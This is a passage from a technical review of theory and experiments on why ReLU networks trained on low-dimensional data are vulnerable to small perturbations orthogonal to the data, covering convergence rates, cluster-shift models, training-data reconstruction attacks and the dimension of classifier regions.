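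Buzaglo and colleagues explain the effect mainly by the speed of convergence. Without weight decay, the weights approach the form that the attack needs only after extremely long training. A small initialization seems to speed this up, and Moroshko and colleagues proved in 2020 that it does for a simplified kind of linear network. With weight decay, the weights are near that form once the gradient is small. Convergence must be at least part of the explanation, because weight decay also made the attack work on a convolutional network, whose filters rarely have frozen components.

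They counted a recovered image as good if its structural similarity to a training image, a standard score with a maximum of 1, was above 0.4. They recovered 40 good images from networks trained on 500 photographs in two classes, and 101 when there were ten classes. The first-layer weights of these networks started at a scale of 0.0001, and Corollary 6.1 would require 0.00023 at this input size. An initialization small enough for the robustness guarantee is therefore in the same range as one that allowed training images to be recovered.

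These experiments used small training sets and up to a million epochs, and the attack typically had to run about 100 times with different settings. From a network trained on 5,000 images, it recovered only a few dozen well. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the same relation between weights and training examples to determine only whether a given example was in the training set (membership inference).

In reply, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that the equations behind the attack have many false solutions when the training inputs don't span the whole input space. If the weights satisfy the equations exactly, every w_i lies in P. A training input x can then be replaced by x + v and x − v, for any v orthogonal to P, each with half of x's coefficient. Both new inputs activate the same neurons and produce the same output as x, and their contributions add up to the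 original contribution of x. Since v can be arbitrarily long, the false training set can be arbitrarily far from the true one. Because the network is completely insensitive to directions orthogonal to P, it gives no information about its training data in those directions.

An attacker can get around this ambiguity by assuming that the training inputs lie in the span P of the weight vectors, since projecting x + v and x − v onto P gives x both times. Other ambiguities remain within P. For example, Refael and colleagues proved that a suitable weighted average can replace two training inputs that have the same label and activate the same neurons. In their experiments, recovery without prior knowledge was poor. When they added 0.5 to every pixel of the training images without telling the attacker, the recovered images showed only vague features of a few training images. When they added 5, the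 attack failed completely.

Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, consider an attacker trying to reconstruct the training data who knows both the starting and the trained weights. Subtracting one from the other cancels the frozen components, and the change in the first layer lies entirely in P. The attacker can therefore estimate P and search only there. On synthetic data and CIFAR-10, this worked better than searching the whole input space. For a simpler model that trains only the output weights, they proved that the width sufficient for recovery depends on the dimension of P rather than on the number of inputs. A large initialization therefore doesn't hide the subspace from an attacker if the starting weights are public, as they are when someone fine-tunes a published model.

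The optimizer also affects how well the training images can be recovered. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted the attack to networks trained with Muon and Adam. In their main experiments, with 500 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, they recovered the clearest images after training with Muon, coarser ones after SGD, and mostly unrecognizable ones after Adam. The gap between Muon and SGD depended on the architecture and the number of examples, but Adam was consistently the most resistant. Habani and colleagues attribute Adam's resistance to the conditions that its weights approach in long training, which depend only on which weights have the largest absolute value and on their signs. They give no formal privacy guarantee for Adam, and Theorems 6.1 and 6.2 don't generally apply to it.

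## Would the sensitivity disappear if training ran long enough?

The sensitivity would disappear in the limit of infinite training, provided the network fits its training data. The frozen components keep their length, but the trained part of the weights keeps growing until the frozen part no longer matters. But with ordinary step sizes, this takes a number of steps exponential in √d.

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song use this limit to object to the 2023 result. They argue that the orthogonal weights converge to zero when training converges, so the vulnerability comes from stopping early and from large initial weights. They grant that initialization is still a factor because real training is always finite, but they deny that it is the main cause of attacks off the data manifold.

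### Where the weights point in the end

The objection relies on a theorem of Lyu and Li about homogeneous networks. Multiplying all the trained weights of such a network by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, where L = 1 in the 2023 setting. This scaling never changes a predicted label, so the labels depend only on the direction of θ, the vector of all trained weights. The normalized margin, which is the output margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, measures how good a direction is.

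Lyu and Li assume that the total logistic loss at some point falls below log 2, which guarantees that every training label is correct. They proved that from then on a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, while ‖θ‖ grows without bound. They also proved that θ can settle only into the direction of a KKT point of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y_j N(x_j) ≥ 1 for every training example j.

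The KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions play the role that a zero derivative plays in a problem without constraints. The best solution satisfies them, but so may worse ones. For the first-layer weights they require

w_i = u_i Σ λ_j y_j a_ij x_j, with the sum running over the training examples.

Here a_ij is 1 if neuron i is active at x_j and 0 if its input is negative. The multipliers λ_j are never negative, and they are zero for every example not on the margin. The right-hand side is a combination of training inputs, so w_i lies in P. Orthogonal perturbations of any length do not change the output of a network with such weights.

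For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li proved this only for gradient flow, the idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their theorem for ordinary gradient descent requires a smooth network. But the objection requires only that the weights grow without bound, because the frozen components' share of the whole weight vector then tends to zero.

Thus only the share converges to zero, not the components themselves, but this is enough for robustness. The lower bound derived for the two remedies shows that, at every stage of training, the shortest orthogonal perturbation that flips the label at x₀ has a length at least proportional to |N(x₀)|. If the output at a training point tends to infinity, so does this length. The linear classifier f = a·s + b behaves the same way. Training increases a but does not change the slope c across the data line, so the boundary slowly turns towards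 the perpendicular to that line.

Haldar and colleagues also describe the 2023 networks as lazily trained, but the theorems of Melamed and colleagues do not require lazy training.

The KKT argument is specific to the Euclidean norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin and the KKT conditions for a general norm. The combination of training examples then equals a subgradient (a generalized derivative) of ½‖θ‖², which need not be a multiple of θ, so it no longer follows that the weights lie in P.

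### How long it takes

The output grows slowly because the loss flattens. Suppose that the loss is averaged over the training set and that every input has length √d. Let q be the output margin. No example has a loss slope steeper than e^(−q), and a gradient step of size η on one example changes the output at another by at most ηd times that slope. One step therefore raises q by at most ηd·e^(−q), which raises e^q by about ηd. After T steps from a starting value q₀,

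q ≤ log(e^(q₀) + ηdT), approximately.

Doubling the output thus means roughly squaring the number of steps.

How large must the output be before the orthogonal distance to the decision boundary equals the input's length, √d? Two earlier results bracket the answer at the standard initialization scale. Under its width condition, Theorem 5.1 supplies a shorter perturbation that flips the label as long as

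|N(x₀)| < (k_opp/m)·√ℓ/(8√2).

The lower bound on the perturbation's length excludes one, with a probability of about 99%, once

|N(x₀)| > √m + √ℓ + 3.

If the width is at most ℓ and k_opp remains a fixed fraction of the width, both thresholds are of order √ℓ. If ℓ is also a fixed fraction of d, they are of order √d. Reaching an output of that size at a point on the margin then takes a number of training steps exponential in √d.

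We can make a rough estimate for real image sizes by using the typical orthogonal gradient, √(kℓ/(md)), and treating the slope as constant. The distance then reaches √d when the output is √(kℓ/m). The table assumes a 32-dimensional data subspace, half the neurons active, a single training image and a step size of 8/d, which is about 0.01 for 784 pixels. Each step adds about 4 to e^q, so the output after T steps is about log(4T).

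| Input size d | Output needed | Steps needed | Distance after a million steps, relative to √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 19 | 7 × 10⁷ | 78% |
| 3,072 | 39 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 39% |
| 150,528 | 274 | 3 × 10¹¹⁸ | 6% |

With more training images, the output margin could grow at most twice as fast as this, and may grow much more slowly. The estimate depends more on the fraction of active neurons. If only a quarter are active, the estimate for a 784-pixel image falls from 70 million steps to about 450,000.

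The objection therefore has some force for small images. A run of seventy million steps is long but possible, and the estimated distance is already 43% of the image's length after only a thousand steps. For images of ImageNet size, no conceivable run would be long enough.

Rounding can also end the process early. In the first row, with a width of 100, a step changes a typical weight by about 0.001·e^(−q). The weight is about 0.036, and single-precision numbers of that size are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart. Once the output q passes 13, the change is less than half this spacing and the computer rounds it away. Most weights then stop moving, which leaves the boundary at about two thirds of the image's length.

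If the output weights are trained too, the distance eventually grows even more slowly. In this case L = 2, and by Lyu and Li's rates the norm of the weights grows like √(log t), where t is the training time. Gradient flow keeps the two layers in balance, so the output weights grow at this rate, and so does the orthogonal gradient, where they multiply the frozen components. The output still grows roughly like log t, so the distance, which is the output divided by the gradient, grows only like √(log t).

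Haldar and colleagues are therefore right about the limit, and their theorem on clustered data assumes that training has reached it. Melamed and colleagues proved that the sensitivity exists at any finite stopping time, and that the length of the perturbation depends on the network's output at that time. The two results are compatible, and which matters more for real images depends on how much the data vary outside the subspace.

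### A network with a proved rate

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved how slowly gradient descent improves robustness in about the smallest network where the question makes sense. The input is a single number x, and the network has two neurons with biases:

Φ(x) = max(w₁x + b₁, 0) − max(w₂x + b₂, 0).

There are two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The output weights are fixed at +1 and −1, and training minimizes the average exponential loss, e^(−q), which behaves like the logistic loss when q is large. The robustness margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearer training point. Its maximum is 1, reached when the boundary is at x = 0.

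In this problem, every KKT point has the form (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (α, α, −α, α) with α > 0, and puts the boundary at 0. Gradient flow therefore converges to the most robust solution once the loss is below 0.5. Gradient descent has the same limit, but with a fixed step size of at most 0.5, and from almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5, the robustness margin after t steps is still short of 1 by Θ(1/ln t), that is, by between two constant multiples of 1/ln t.

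The proof follows the two neurons until each has specialized, so that the first is active only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. From then on, every step adds the same amount to w₁ and b₁, so w₁ − b₁ never changes. Every step also subtracts from w₂ what it adds to b₂, so w₂ + b₂ never changes. The boundary lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The denominator grows like ln t. The numerator converges to half the sum of the two conserved quantities, because the neuron with the larger loss takes larger steps until the two balance. This limit is zero only by an exact coincidence in the starting weights. Otherwise, the boundary approaches 0 no faster than 1/ln t.

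The freezing argument applies here to each neuron separately. A bias acts like a weight on a constant second input of 1, so the training points become (1, 1) and (−1, 1). No direction in the plane is orthogonal to both points, but after specialization each neuron receives gradients from only one of them, so the part of its weights orthogonal to that point stays fixed. What remains of the initialization can therefore delay robustness inside the data subspace too.

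In one example, w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25, the biases are zero and the step size is 0.3. The boundary starts at 0, the best possible place, but training moves it to about 0.21 within a hundred steps. It then moves back slowly, to 0.17 after a thousand steps and 0.09 after a million. Reaching 0.01 would take about 10⁵⁶ steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that x* ≥ 1/(25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)) for all t ≥ 7/η when the starting weights are in this region (w₁ between 2.7 and 3, w₂ between −0.5 and 0). After a million steps, this bound guarantees a displacement of only 0.01, about a ninth of the calculated displacement. They conclude that standard He initialization, which draws both weights from a normal distribution with variance 2, gets stuck in this way with constant probability. The constant is small, since only about one draw in 650 falls in the region.

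The abstract refers to several natural initializations, but the experiment uses only He initialization, with 10,000 draws and a step size of 0.05. In 2,368 runs the network learned to classify both points, which required w₁ to start positive and w₂ negative. In all of these runs the numerator settled close to its predicted limit, mostly within a few hundred thousand steps. That limit exceeds 1 in about 10% of the successful runs. In those runs, bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum would take a denominator of about 100, which would require on the order of e^100 ≈ 10⁴³ steps.

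Convergence is slow in the last part of the way to the optimum. In the worked case, the network's margin is never more than about a fifth below the best possible, which hardly amounts to adversarial vulnerability. By contrast, the orthogonal perturbations described in 2023 can be a small fraction of the input's length. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because such a slow pair of neurons can arise inside them. This is plausible, and the estimate for the frozen components also suggests it, but they did not prove it.

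They also cite the 2023 paper as an example of gradient flow leading to KKT points with a suboptimal robustness margin, but the paper does not prove this. Its Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 concern gradient descent and SGD stopped at a finite time. The perturbations in these theorems exist only because the weights have not yet reached an exact KKT point, where the orthogonal gradient is zero. The paper does describe an earlier theorem of this kind, by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), for training points that are nearly orthogonal to one another.

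### Faster ways to the same limit

Weight decay shrinks the frozen components exponentially, halving them every 6,900 steps when ηλ = 0.0001. Without weight decay, at the pace in the table, doubling the distance reached after 100,000 steps takes about 40 billion steps. Under weight decay, the orthogonal weights themselves also converge to zero, as the objection claims, and the other weights need not grow without bound.

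Another way is to enlarge the steps as the loss shrinks. If the step size is proportional to 1/loss, it cancels the factor e^(−q) that slowed progress, and each step raises the output by about the same amount. The output would then outgrow the frozen components in √d steps, up to a constant factor.

This advantage has been proven for linear classifiers. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2021 showing that gradient descent with loss-scaled steps approaches the largest margin at a rate of 1/t instead of 1/ln t. A 2024 method that also rescales the weights during training reaches a rate of e^(−t). Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that neither guarantee carries over to ReLU networks, where an oversized step can permanently switch off a neuron and the faster method may not favour the same solutions.

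Lyu and Li tried loss-scaled steps on a convolutional network for MNIST, reducing the step whenever the loss would have risen. The training loss fell to 10⁻¹⁰ after 38 epochs, 10⁻¹²⁰ after 935 and about 10⁻⁸⁸² after 10,000. They had to rewrite the loss computation because standard number formats cannot represent such small values. The final loss corresponds to an output margin of about 2,000, which a constant step size could never reach. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the normalized margin grew 21-fold, while test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%.

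The network also became noticeably harder to attack, on both training and test images. Most of the gain came by epoch 935, and the remaining 9,000 epochs added little or nothing at some perturbation sizes. The network was convolutional and the attack could change any pixel, so the experiment does not test the orthogonal directions. No comparable run exists for a fully connected network on data in a subspace, where the orthogonal distance is predicted to grow in proportion to the output.

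## What if the data do not lie exactly in a subspace?

When the data lie only near a subspace, training changes the weights in every direction, but it changes them so slowly in directions where the data vary very little that much of the random initialization can remain after an ordinary training run. If groups of examples are also displaced from one another, the network learns to respond to the displacements, which creates a second kind of sensitivity that a smaller initialization doesn't remove.

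### How flat are image datasets?

Melamed and colleagues supported their assumption with a principal component analysis (PCA) of two image datasets, counting the directions needed to capture most of the variance. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* instead estimates the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within the data.

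| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | 784 | 3,072 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 86 | 98 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 153 | 216 |
| Intrinsic dimension, local PCA | 38 | 9 |
| Intrinsic dimension, maximum likelihood | 13 | 28 |
| Intrinsic dimension, two nearest neighbours | 15 | 32 |

Local PCA counts the main directions of variation within small neighbourhoods. The other two methods use the distances between neighbouring images. The estimates differ by a factor of about three, but all are far below the number of PCA components.

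A curved surface spans a linear subspace of higher dimension than the surface itself. For example, an image of a single bright dot in a row of 28 pixels can be described by one number, the dot's position. But images with the dot in different pixels are orthogonal, so together they span 28 dimensions. The freezing argument depends on the span, so a low intrinsic dimension does not by itself freeze any weights.

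The PCA figures don't show that any direction is exactly frozen either. A direction is frozen only if the data have no component in it, and in MNIST the remaining 5% of the variance is spread over the other 631 directions.

Pixels that are always black do give such directions. In MNIST, only 65 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images, according to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019). The makers of MNIST fitted each digit into a box of 20 × 20 pixels and placed the digit's centre of mass at the centre of a 28 × 28 image, according to *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018). The position of the box therefore varies with the digit's shape. If the box were always in the middle, 384 pixels would stay black.

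For a fully connected network trained on unmodified MNIST, ℓ is therefore at least 65. With exactly 65 directions and half the neurons active, the typical orthogonal gradient is √(0.5 · 65/784) ≈ 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a 32-dimensional data subspace. With a gradient of 0.20, canceling an output of 5 takes a perturbation of length 25, almost the length of the image (28). Theorem 5.1 does not apply, because it requires 258 orthogonal directions even for a network with two neurons.

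Preprocessing matters slightly. If it subtracts the same number from every pixel, the pixels that are black in every image become constant non-zero inputs. Together they act like a single bias, which leaves 64 frozen directions among them.

### Directions with little variance

The linear classifier from the line y = x shows what happens when the data vary slightly across the line. For a point at position s along the line and t across it, the output is

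f = a·s + c·t + b.

Suppose t has mean zero and a small variance σ², and is independent of s and the label. With the logistic loss, the average gradient with respect to c is then approximately κσ²c, where κ is the average of p(1 − p) and p = 1/(1 + e^q) for an example with label times output q. A gradient step of size η gives

new c = (1 − ηκσ²)·c.

This has the same form as weight decay with λ = κσ². c shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance σ², so it does not change if σ is zero. A direction with a hundredth of another's standard deviation trains 10,000 times more slowly.

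The factor κ is at most 1/4, and it falls as the classifier becomes confident. For σ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, halving c takes at least 280,000 steps, and about 10 million once the outputs are around 5. If t carries information about the label, training instead moves c towards a useful non-zero value, but still slowly.

In a two-layer network, the combined slope Σ u_i h_i over the active neurons shrinks in the same way, at k/m times the rate, as long as the same neurons stay active. The individual h_i do not have to shrink, because the data constrain only their combined effect.

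For MNIST images scaled to length 28, the average variance in the 631 leftover directions is at most 0.062. With a step size of 0.01, halving a linear classifier's slope in a direction with that variance takes at least 4,500 steps, and about 170,000 when the classifier's outputs are around 5. With batches of 100 images, that is between 7 and 280 passes through the data. Training therefore changes the slope in an average leftover direction slowly, and barely changes it in the directions with the least variance.

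*Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) reaches similar conclusions. It shows that, with enough training examples, noise orthogonal to the data subspace can control the otherwise untrainable weights. For linear networks, it proves that these weights shrink only slowly.

*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024), a follow-up to the work on intrinsic-dimension estimates, also studies this slow convergence. It argues that gradient descent converges poorly in low-variance directions, and that this makes a network vulnerable when the high-variance directions alone cannot separate the classes. The theory covers logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In the experiments, very long training and second-order optimizers each greatly improved robustness. A second-order method divides the gradient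 by the curvature of the loss. In the example above, the curvature in c is also κσ², so a single step would remove the tilt however small σ is.

### Clusters with random shifts

The first paper by Haldar, Xing and Song replaces the single subspace with K clusters, each with its own label y_j. An example from cluster j has the form

x = M(μ_j + ξ) + ζ_j + ω.

The signal μ_j + ξ has r coordinates and is the sum of the cluster's centre and the example's deviation from it. The matrix M maps the signal into the d-dimensional input space without changing lengths or angles. All examples in a cluster share one random shift ζ_j, whose d coordinates are independent and normal with variance τ². The last term, ω, is noise of length at most 1.

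Each cluster therefore lies close to its own r-dimensional flat sheet, and the sheets are parallel. Haldar, Xing and Song call directions along the sheets on-manifold and directions perpendicular to them off-manifold. The number of off-manifold directions, g = d − r, is the dimension gap.

They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with biases. They assume that training has converged to a KKT point, so initialization no longer matters. Their Theorem 4.1 states that this network correctly labels a new example from any of the clusters with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d/16).

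Theorem 4.2 states that the same network has universal perturbations of both kinds. The off-manifold one runs along

u = Σ y_j ζ_j⊥, with the sum running over the clusters,

where ζ_j⊥ is the off-manifold part of the shift. At a KKT point, the off-manifold part of every first-layer weight vector is a combination of these shifts, apart from noise. In a neuron with a positive output weight, shifts of positive clusters have coefficients of at least zero, and shifts of negative clusters have coefficients of at most zero. By the argument behind Theorem 5.1 of Melamed and colleagues, with cluster shifts in place of frozen components, a step along −u therefore lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input of every neuron with a negative one.

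The theorem bounds the Euclidean (L2) length of each perturbation and its largest change to any single coordinate (the L∞ length). Up to constants, and with c as the smaller class's share of the clusters, the bounds are:

| Perturbation | L2 length | L∞ length |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | r/(cτ√(Kg)) | r√(2 log 2g)/(cgτ) |
| On-manifold | √r/(c√(K(2 + τ²))) | (√r + τ√(2 log 2r))/(c(2 + τ²)) |

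For a fixed τ, both off-manifold bounds fall as the gap grows. But τ cannot stay fixed, because the assumptions limit τ² to the order of r/d. The simulations use two choices, τ² = 1/d and τ² = r/d, which make the shifts about 1 and √r long. As d grows with r fixed, the off-manifold bounds approach:

| Shift variance | L2 length | L∞ length |
|---|---|---|
| τ² = 1/d | r/(c√K) | r√(2 log 2d)/(c√d) |
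| τ² = r/d | √r/(c√K) | √(2r log 2d)/(c√d) |

The paper gives only the first L2 limit, r/(c√K), although it refers to shifts of order r/d, for which the limit is √r times smaller. It also says that a smaller τ² gives a smaller bound than the corresponding one in Melamed et al. The formula implies the opposite, because τ is in the denominator. Small shifts leave the converged network with small off-manifold weights, so an attacker has to move the input farther.

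In Euclidean length, the on-manifold bound tends to √r/(c√K), which equals the off-manifold bound for the larger shifts and is shorter by a factor of √r for the smaller ones. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the network is more vulnerable in off-manifold directions when perturbations are measured this way. Haldar, Xing and Song acknowledge that on-manifold perturbations can be somewhat shorter and emphasize the L∞ length, which tends to zero only for the off-manifold perturbation.

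The contrast between the on-manifold and off-manifold L∞ bounds is weaker than it appears. All four bounds are upper bounds, so the constant on-manifold L∞ bound doesn't prove that the perturbation stays large. The on-manifold Euclidean bound is √K times smaller, and it also limits the L∞ length, because no coordinate of a vector can exceed its Euclidean length. The off-manifold L∞ length shrinks mainly because a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length spreads over more coordinates. If M also spreads the signal evenly, the input's coordinates shrink like √(r/d). For τ² = r/d, the perturbation then stays at about √(2 log 2d)/c times the size of a typical input coordinate.

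Neither choice of τ² satisfies the assumptions as written. With two clusters, the off-manifold result requires gτ² to be above about 2,870, but τ² = 1/d makes it less than 1. With τ² = r/d it can be large enough, but the shifts then violate the assumption that different clusters are nearly orthogonal. That assumption alone requires the signal to have more than two million dimensions, whereas real images are estimated to have a few dozen. The theorem therefore describes a mechanism in the limit of very high dimensions, and the evidence for realistic sizes comes from the experiments.

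### A different weakness from the frozen components

If the examples vary in all r signal directions, u lies in the span of the training data, up to noise. This is because subtracting the signal part from an example leaves the off-manifold shift of its cluster, and u is a combination of these shifts. Without noise, the training set spans at most r + K dimensions, so at least d − r − K directions are orthogonal to every training input. At a KKT point, perturbing an input in these directions does not change the network's output.

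So "off-manifold" here does not mean the same as "orthogonal to the data subspace". With one cluster per class, u is ζ_1⊥ − ζ_2⊥, and moving an input from the positive cluster by −u puts it exactly on the negative cluster's sheet. Unlike an orthogonal perturbation, this moves the input towards real examples of the other class.

Haldar, Xing and Song call off-manifold attacks unnatural because a person would still give the perturbed input its original label. Their example is a handwritten 5 that a network classifies as a 3 after faint changes to the background. "Unnatural" is a reasonable description of that example, but in their model the shifts carry information about the label, so a classifier that uses them is not making an obvious mistake.

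Unlike the direction s in Theorem 5.1, u depends only on the data, so networks trained from different starting weights would share it.

### Simulations with smaller starting weights

To test the theory, Haldar, Xing and Song generated 1,000 training examples with r = 100 and trained networks with 2,000 neurons, usually for 1,000 steps of gradient descent. They then increased the strength of an attack until accuracy on test data fell to 10%, repeating each experiment ten times. As the input dimension d grew, shorter off-manifold perturbations were enough to reduce accuracy to this level, and a larger part of the unrestricted attack lay off the manifold. When they kept d at 2,000 and increased r instead, the networks became more robust.

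Frozen weight components would produce the same trends, because these networks started from standard random weights and were trained for a finite time. The gradient in Theorem 4.1 also grows with ℓ/d, which rises towards 1 as d increases.

Two further sets of runs help to separate the explanations. In one, the starting weights were 1% of their usual size. In the other, Haldar, Xing and Song used a weight decay of 0.1 for 500 steps, which shrinks the frozen components by a factor of about 150 at their step size of 0.1. By Theorem 6.1, if frozen components had caused most of the sensitivity, the off-manifold perturbations would have had to become around 100 times longer, but robustness improved only slightly.

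This is good evidence that the learned response to the shifts dominates in these simulations. It doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, because the theorem concerns only directions orthogonal to all the training data, and the off-manifold attack could also use the shift directions. An attack confined to the exactly orthogonal directions would have tested the theorem, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Padded digits and larger photographs

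Haldar, Xing and Song also increased the dimension gap of real images by surrounding MNIST digits with a border of grey pixels. The border adds dimensions but no information, and it leaves all distances between images unchanged. A border three pixels wide raises the input size from 784 to 1,156. They trained a small convolutional network 30 times for each border width. As the border grew, shorter perturbations were enough to fool the network, until the effect levelled off. They found the same pattern under L∞ attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

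Theorem 4.2 does not explain this result well, because the border is the same in every image and so adds no shifts between clusters. Frozen weights are a more direct explanation, even though the first layers are convolutional. Once the border is about ten pixels wide, some features entering the first fully connected layer depend only on grey pixels. Within a channel, these features have the same value at every position and in every image. The weights connecting them to a given neuron therefore receive identical updates, even with Adam, the optimizer used here, so the random differences between those weights never change. An attacker can exploit these differences by changing the border. The experiment didn't measure how much of the effect comes from them.

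A third experiment used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at three resolutions. From 64 × 64 to 320 × 320 pixels, the input dimension rises from 12,288 to 307,200, but the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changes (from 29 to 31 by the two-nearest-neighbours method). ResNet-18 networks reached about 99% accuracy at every resolution but were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks at higher resolutions.

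The result fits the argument about the dimension gap, but resolution changes other things too. Enlarging a picture fivefold in each direction multiplies distances between images by about five, whereas in the model they stay the same. Each filter also covers a 25th as much of the picture, so the network may rely on finer textures. Tanay and Griffin found no such loss of robustness when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier, so extra pixels alone do not always make a classifier less robust.

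### Why adversarial training helps

Haldar, Xing and Song argue that adversarial training works because it closes the dimension gap. It replaces each example with the worst input within a distance ε, and the balls of radius ε around the examples are d-dimensional. They add that filling all d dimensions requires many more examples, which would explain why adversarial training needs so much data.

Full dimension cannot be the whole explanation, since random noise also fills all d dimensions and straightens the boundary only slowly. The linear classifier shows the difference. For data exactly on the line, the worst perturbation of length ε lowers the label times output by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ = √(a² + c²). The gradient with respect to c is then the average of p, evaluated at the perturbed inputs, times

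εc/‖w‖.

The effect of adversarial training is proportional to ε, whereas the effect of random noise is proportional to σ². With ‖w‖ = 1 and ε = σ = 0.01, adversarial training shrinks c at least 100 times faster than random noise does. The attack always pushes in the direction the boundary tilts, so its effects add up instead of cancelling.

### Curved surfaces

Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem. They ask under what conditions on the manifold, the data distribution and the network a small perturbation of a point x₀, orthogonal to the manifold's tangent space at x₀, changes the network's prediction. A linear subspace is the special case in which the tangent space is the same at every point.

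The freezing argument fails when the data lie on a curved manifold, because the tangent space changes direction from point to point. On the unit circle, for example, the direction orthogonal to the curve at (1, 0) is (1, 0) itself. Training points elsewhere on the circle have components in that direction, so training changes the weights along it. The random part of the weights is then no longer independent of what the network has learned, and the proofs depend on that independence.

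The 2023 theorems already cover some curved manifolds. If a manifold lies in a linear subspace of fewer than d dimensions, every direction orthogonal to the subspace is also orthogonal to the manifold, and the theorems apply with ℓ counted from the subspace. A circle in a plane through the origin is one example. The hard case is a manifold that curves through all d dimensions, as the manifold of photographs probably does.

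The cluster model goes partly beyond a single subspace, but its sheets are flat and parallel, so the tangent space is the same everywhere. According to *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, adding noise is also riskier when the data are curved, because it can reduce accuracy and make the optimization problem ill-conditioned. Adapting the noise to the manifold's geometry can limit the loss of accuracy.

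### The regions that classifiers assign to a class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures the dimension of a classifier's regions instead of the data's. A class's region is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. The paper samples this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the input is inside it. It estimates the region's dimension with the participation ratio of the samples, which is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if it is spread evenly over all d directions.

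For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had similarly high values, even when a meaningless string of letters replaced the class name.

Salvatore and colleagues propose that these huge regions cause adversarial examples, since a region that nearly fills the input space is close to every input. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions in 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 for low-dimensional regions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had regions with lower participation ratios. The most robust networks still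 had ratios of about 250, and a person could recognize samples only from their lowest-dimensional regions.

The correlation is informative, but the word "dimension" can be misleading. A classifier's output is continuous, so if it gives a class a probability above 90% on one input, it does the same on all sufficiently close inputs. The region of such inputs therefore has the full d dimensions, even in a robust network. The set of images that a person would call a cat also has d dimensions, because a slight change to any pixel leaves the cat recognizable. Comparing the network's whole region with a set of natural photographs therefore exaggerates the difference.

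The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, which depends partly on how they were obtained. Random noise varies equally in all directions. If a short step from noise is enough for the network to classify a sample confidently, the samples are still mostly noise and so have high dimension. The method itself therefore produces some of the relation between high dimension and short distance.

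A high-dimensional region does not always make a network sensitive, either. If all first-layer weight vectors lie in the data subspace P, the output does not depend on the ℓ directions orthogonal to P, so each class's region extends without limit along all of them. Samples started from noise would keep all their variation in these directions, but no orthogonal perturbation could change the network's output.

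## Is the network robust once the orthogonal weights are gone?

The network can still be fragile. Orthogonal perturbations no longer affect its output, but a small perturbation within the data subspace P may change its classification. The smaller initialization that Melamed and colleagues tested hardly changed the distance to the decision boundary within P. For some datasets, gradient training provably leads to such a weakness, even though robust networks exist.

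### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, considered n training points of length √d that are nearly orthogonal to one another. If ρ is the largest absolute dot product between two of the points, their theorem requires

n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(ρ + 1)).

The network has two trained layers, biases and any width. Training has converged to the direction of a KKT point, so no frozen components remain. The theorem uses one direction,

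q = Σ y_i x_i, with the sum running over the training points.

Subtracting a suitable multiple of q from any training point labelled +1 makes the network classify it as −1, and adding the same multiple to any training point labelled −1 makes the network classify it as +1. If each class has at least a fixed share of the points, this perturbation has length at most a constant times √(d/n). When n is proportional to d and ρ stays bounded, the perturbation has constant length, while the length of the inputs grows like √d.

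The proof resembles the one for the cluster shifts of Haldar and colleagues, but uses training inputs in place of shifts. In the dot product of a training input with q, the input's own term has size d, and its overlaps with the other training inputs total at most nρ. The limit on n keeps this total below about d/3. A step along −q therefore never raises the input to a neuron with a positive output weight and never lowers the input to a neuron with a negative output weight.

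Unlike the proof of Theorem 5.1 by Melamed and colleagues, this proof also uses opposing neurons that start inactive. It can do so because the KKT conditions limit how negative their inputs can be. The first part of the perturbation raises the inputs of all opposing neurons to at least zero, and the rest changes the output.

Training to convergence with weight decay gives weight vectors of the same form, so a step along −q moves the neurons' inputs in the same directions. But the bound on the step's length is proved only for KKT points.

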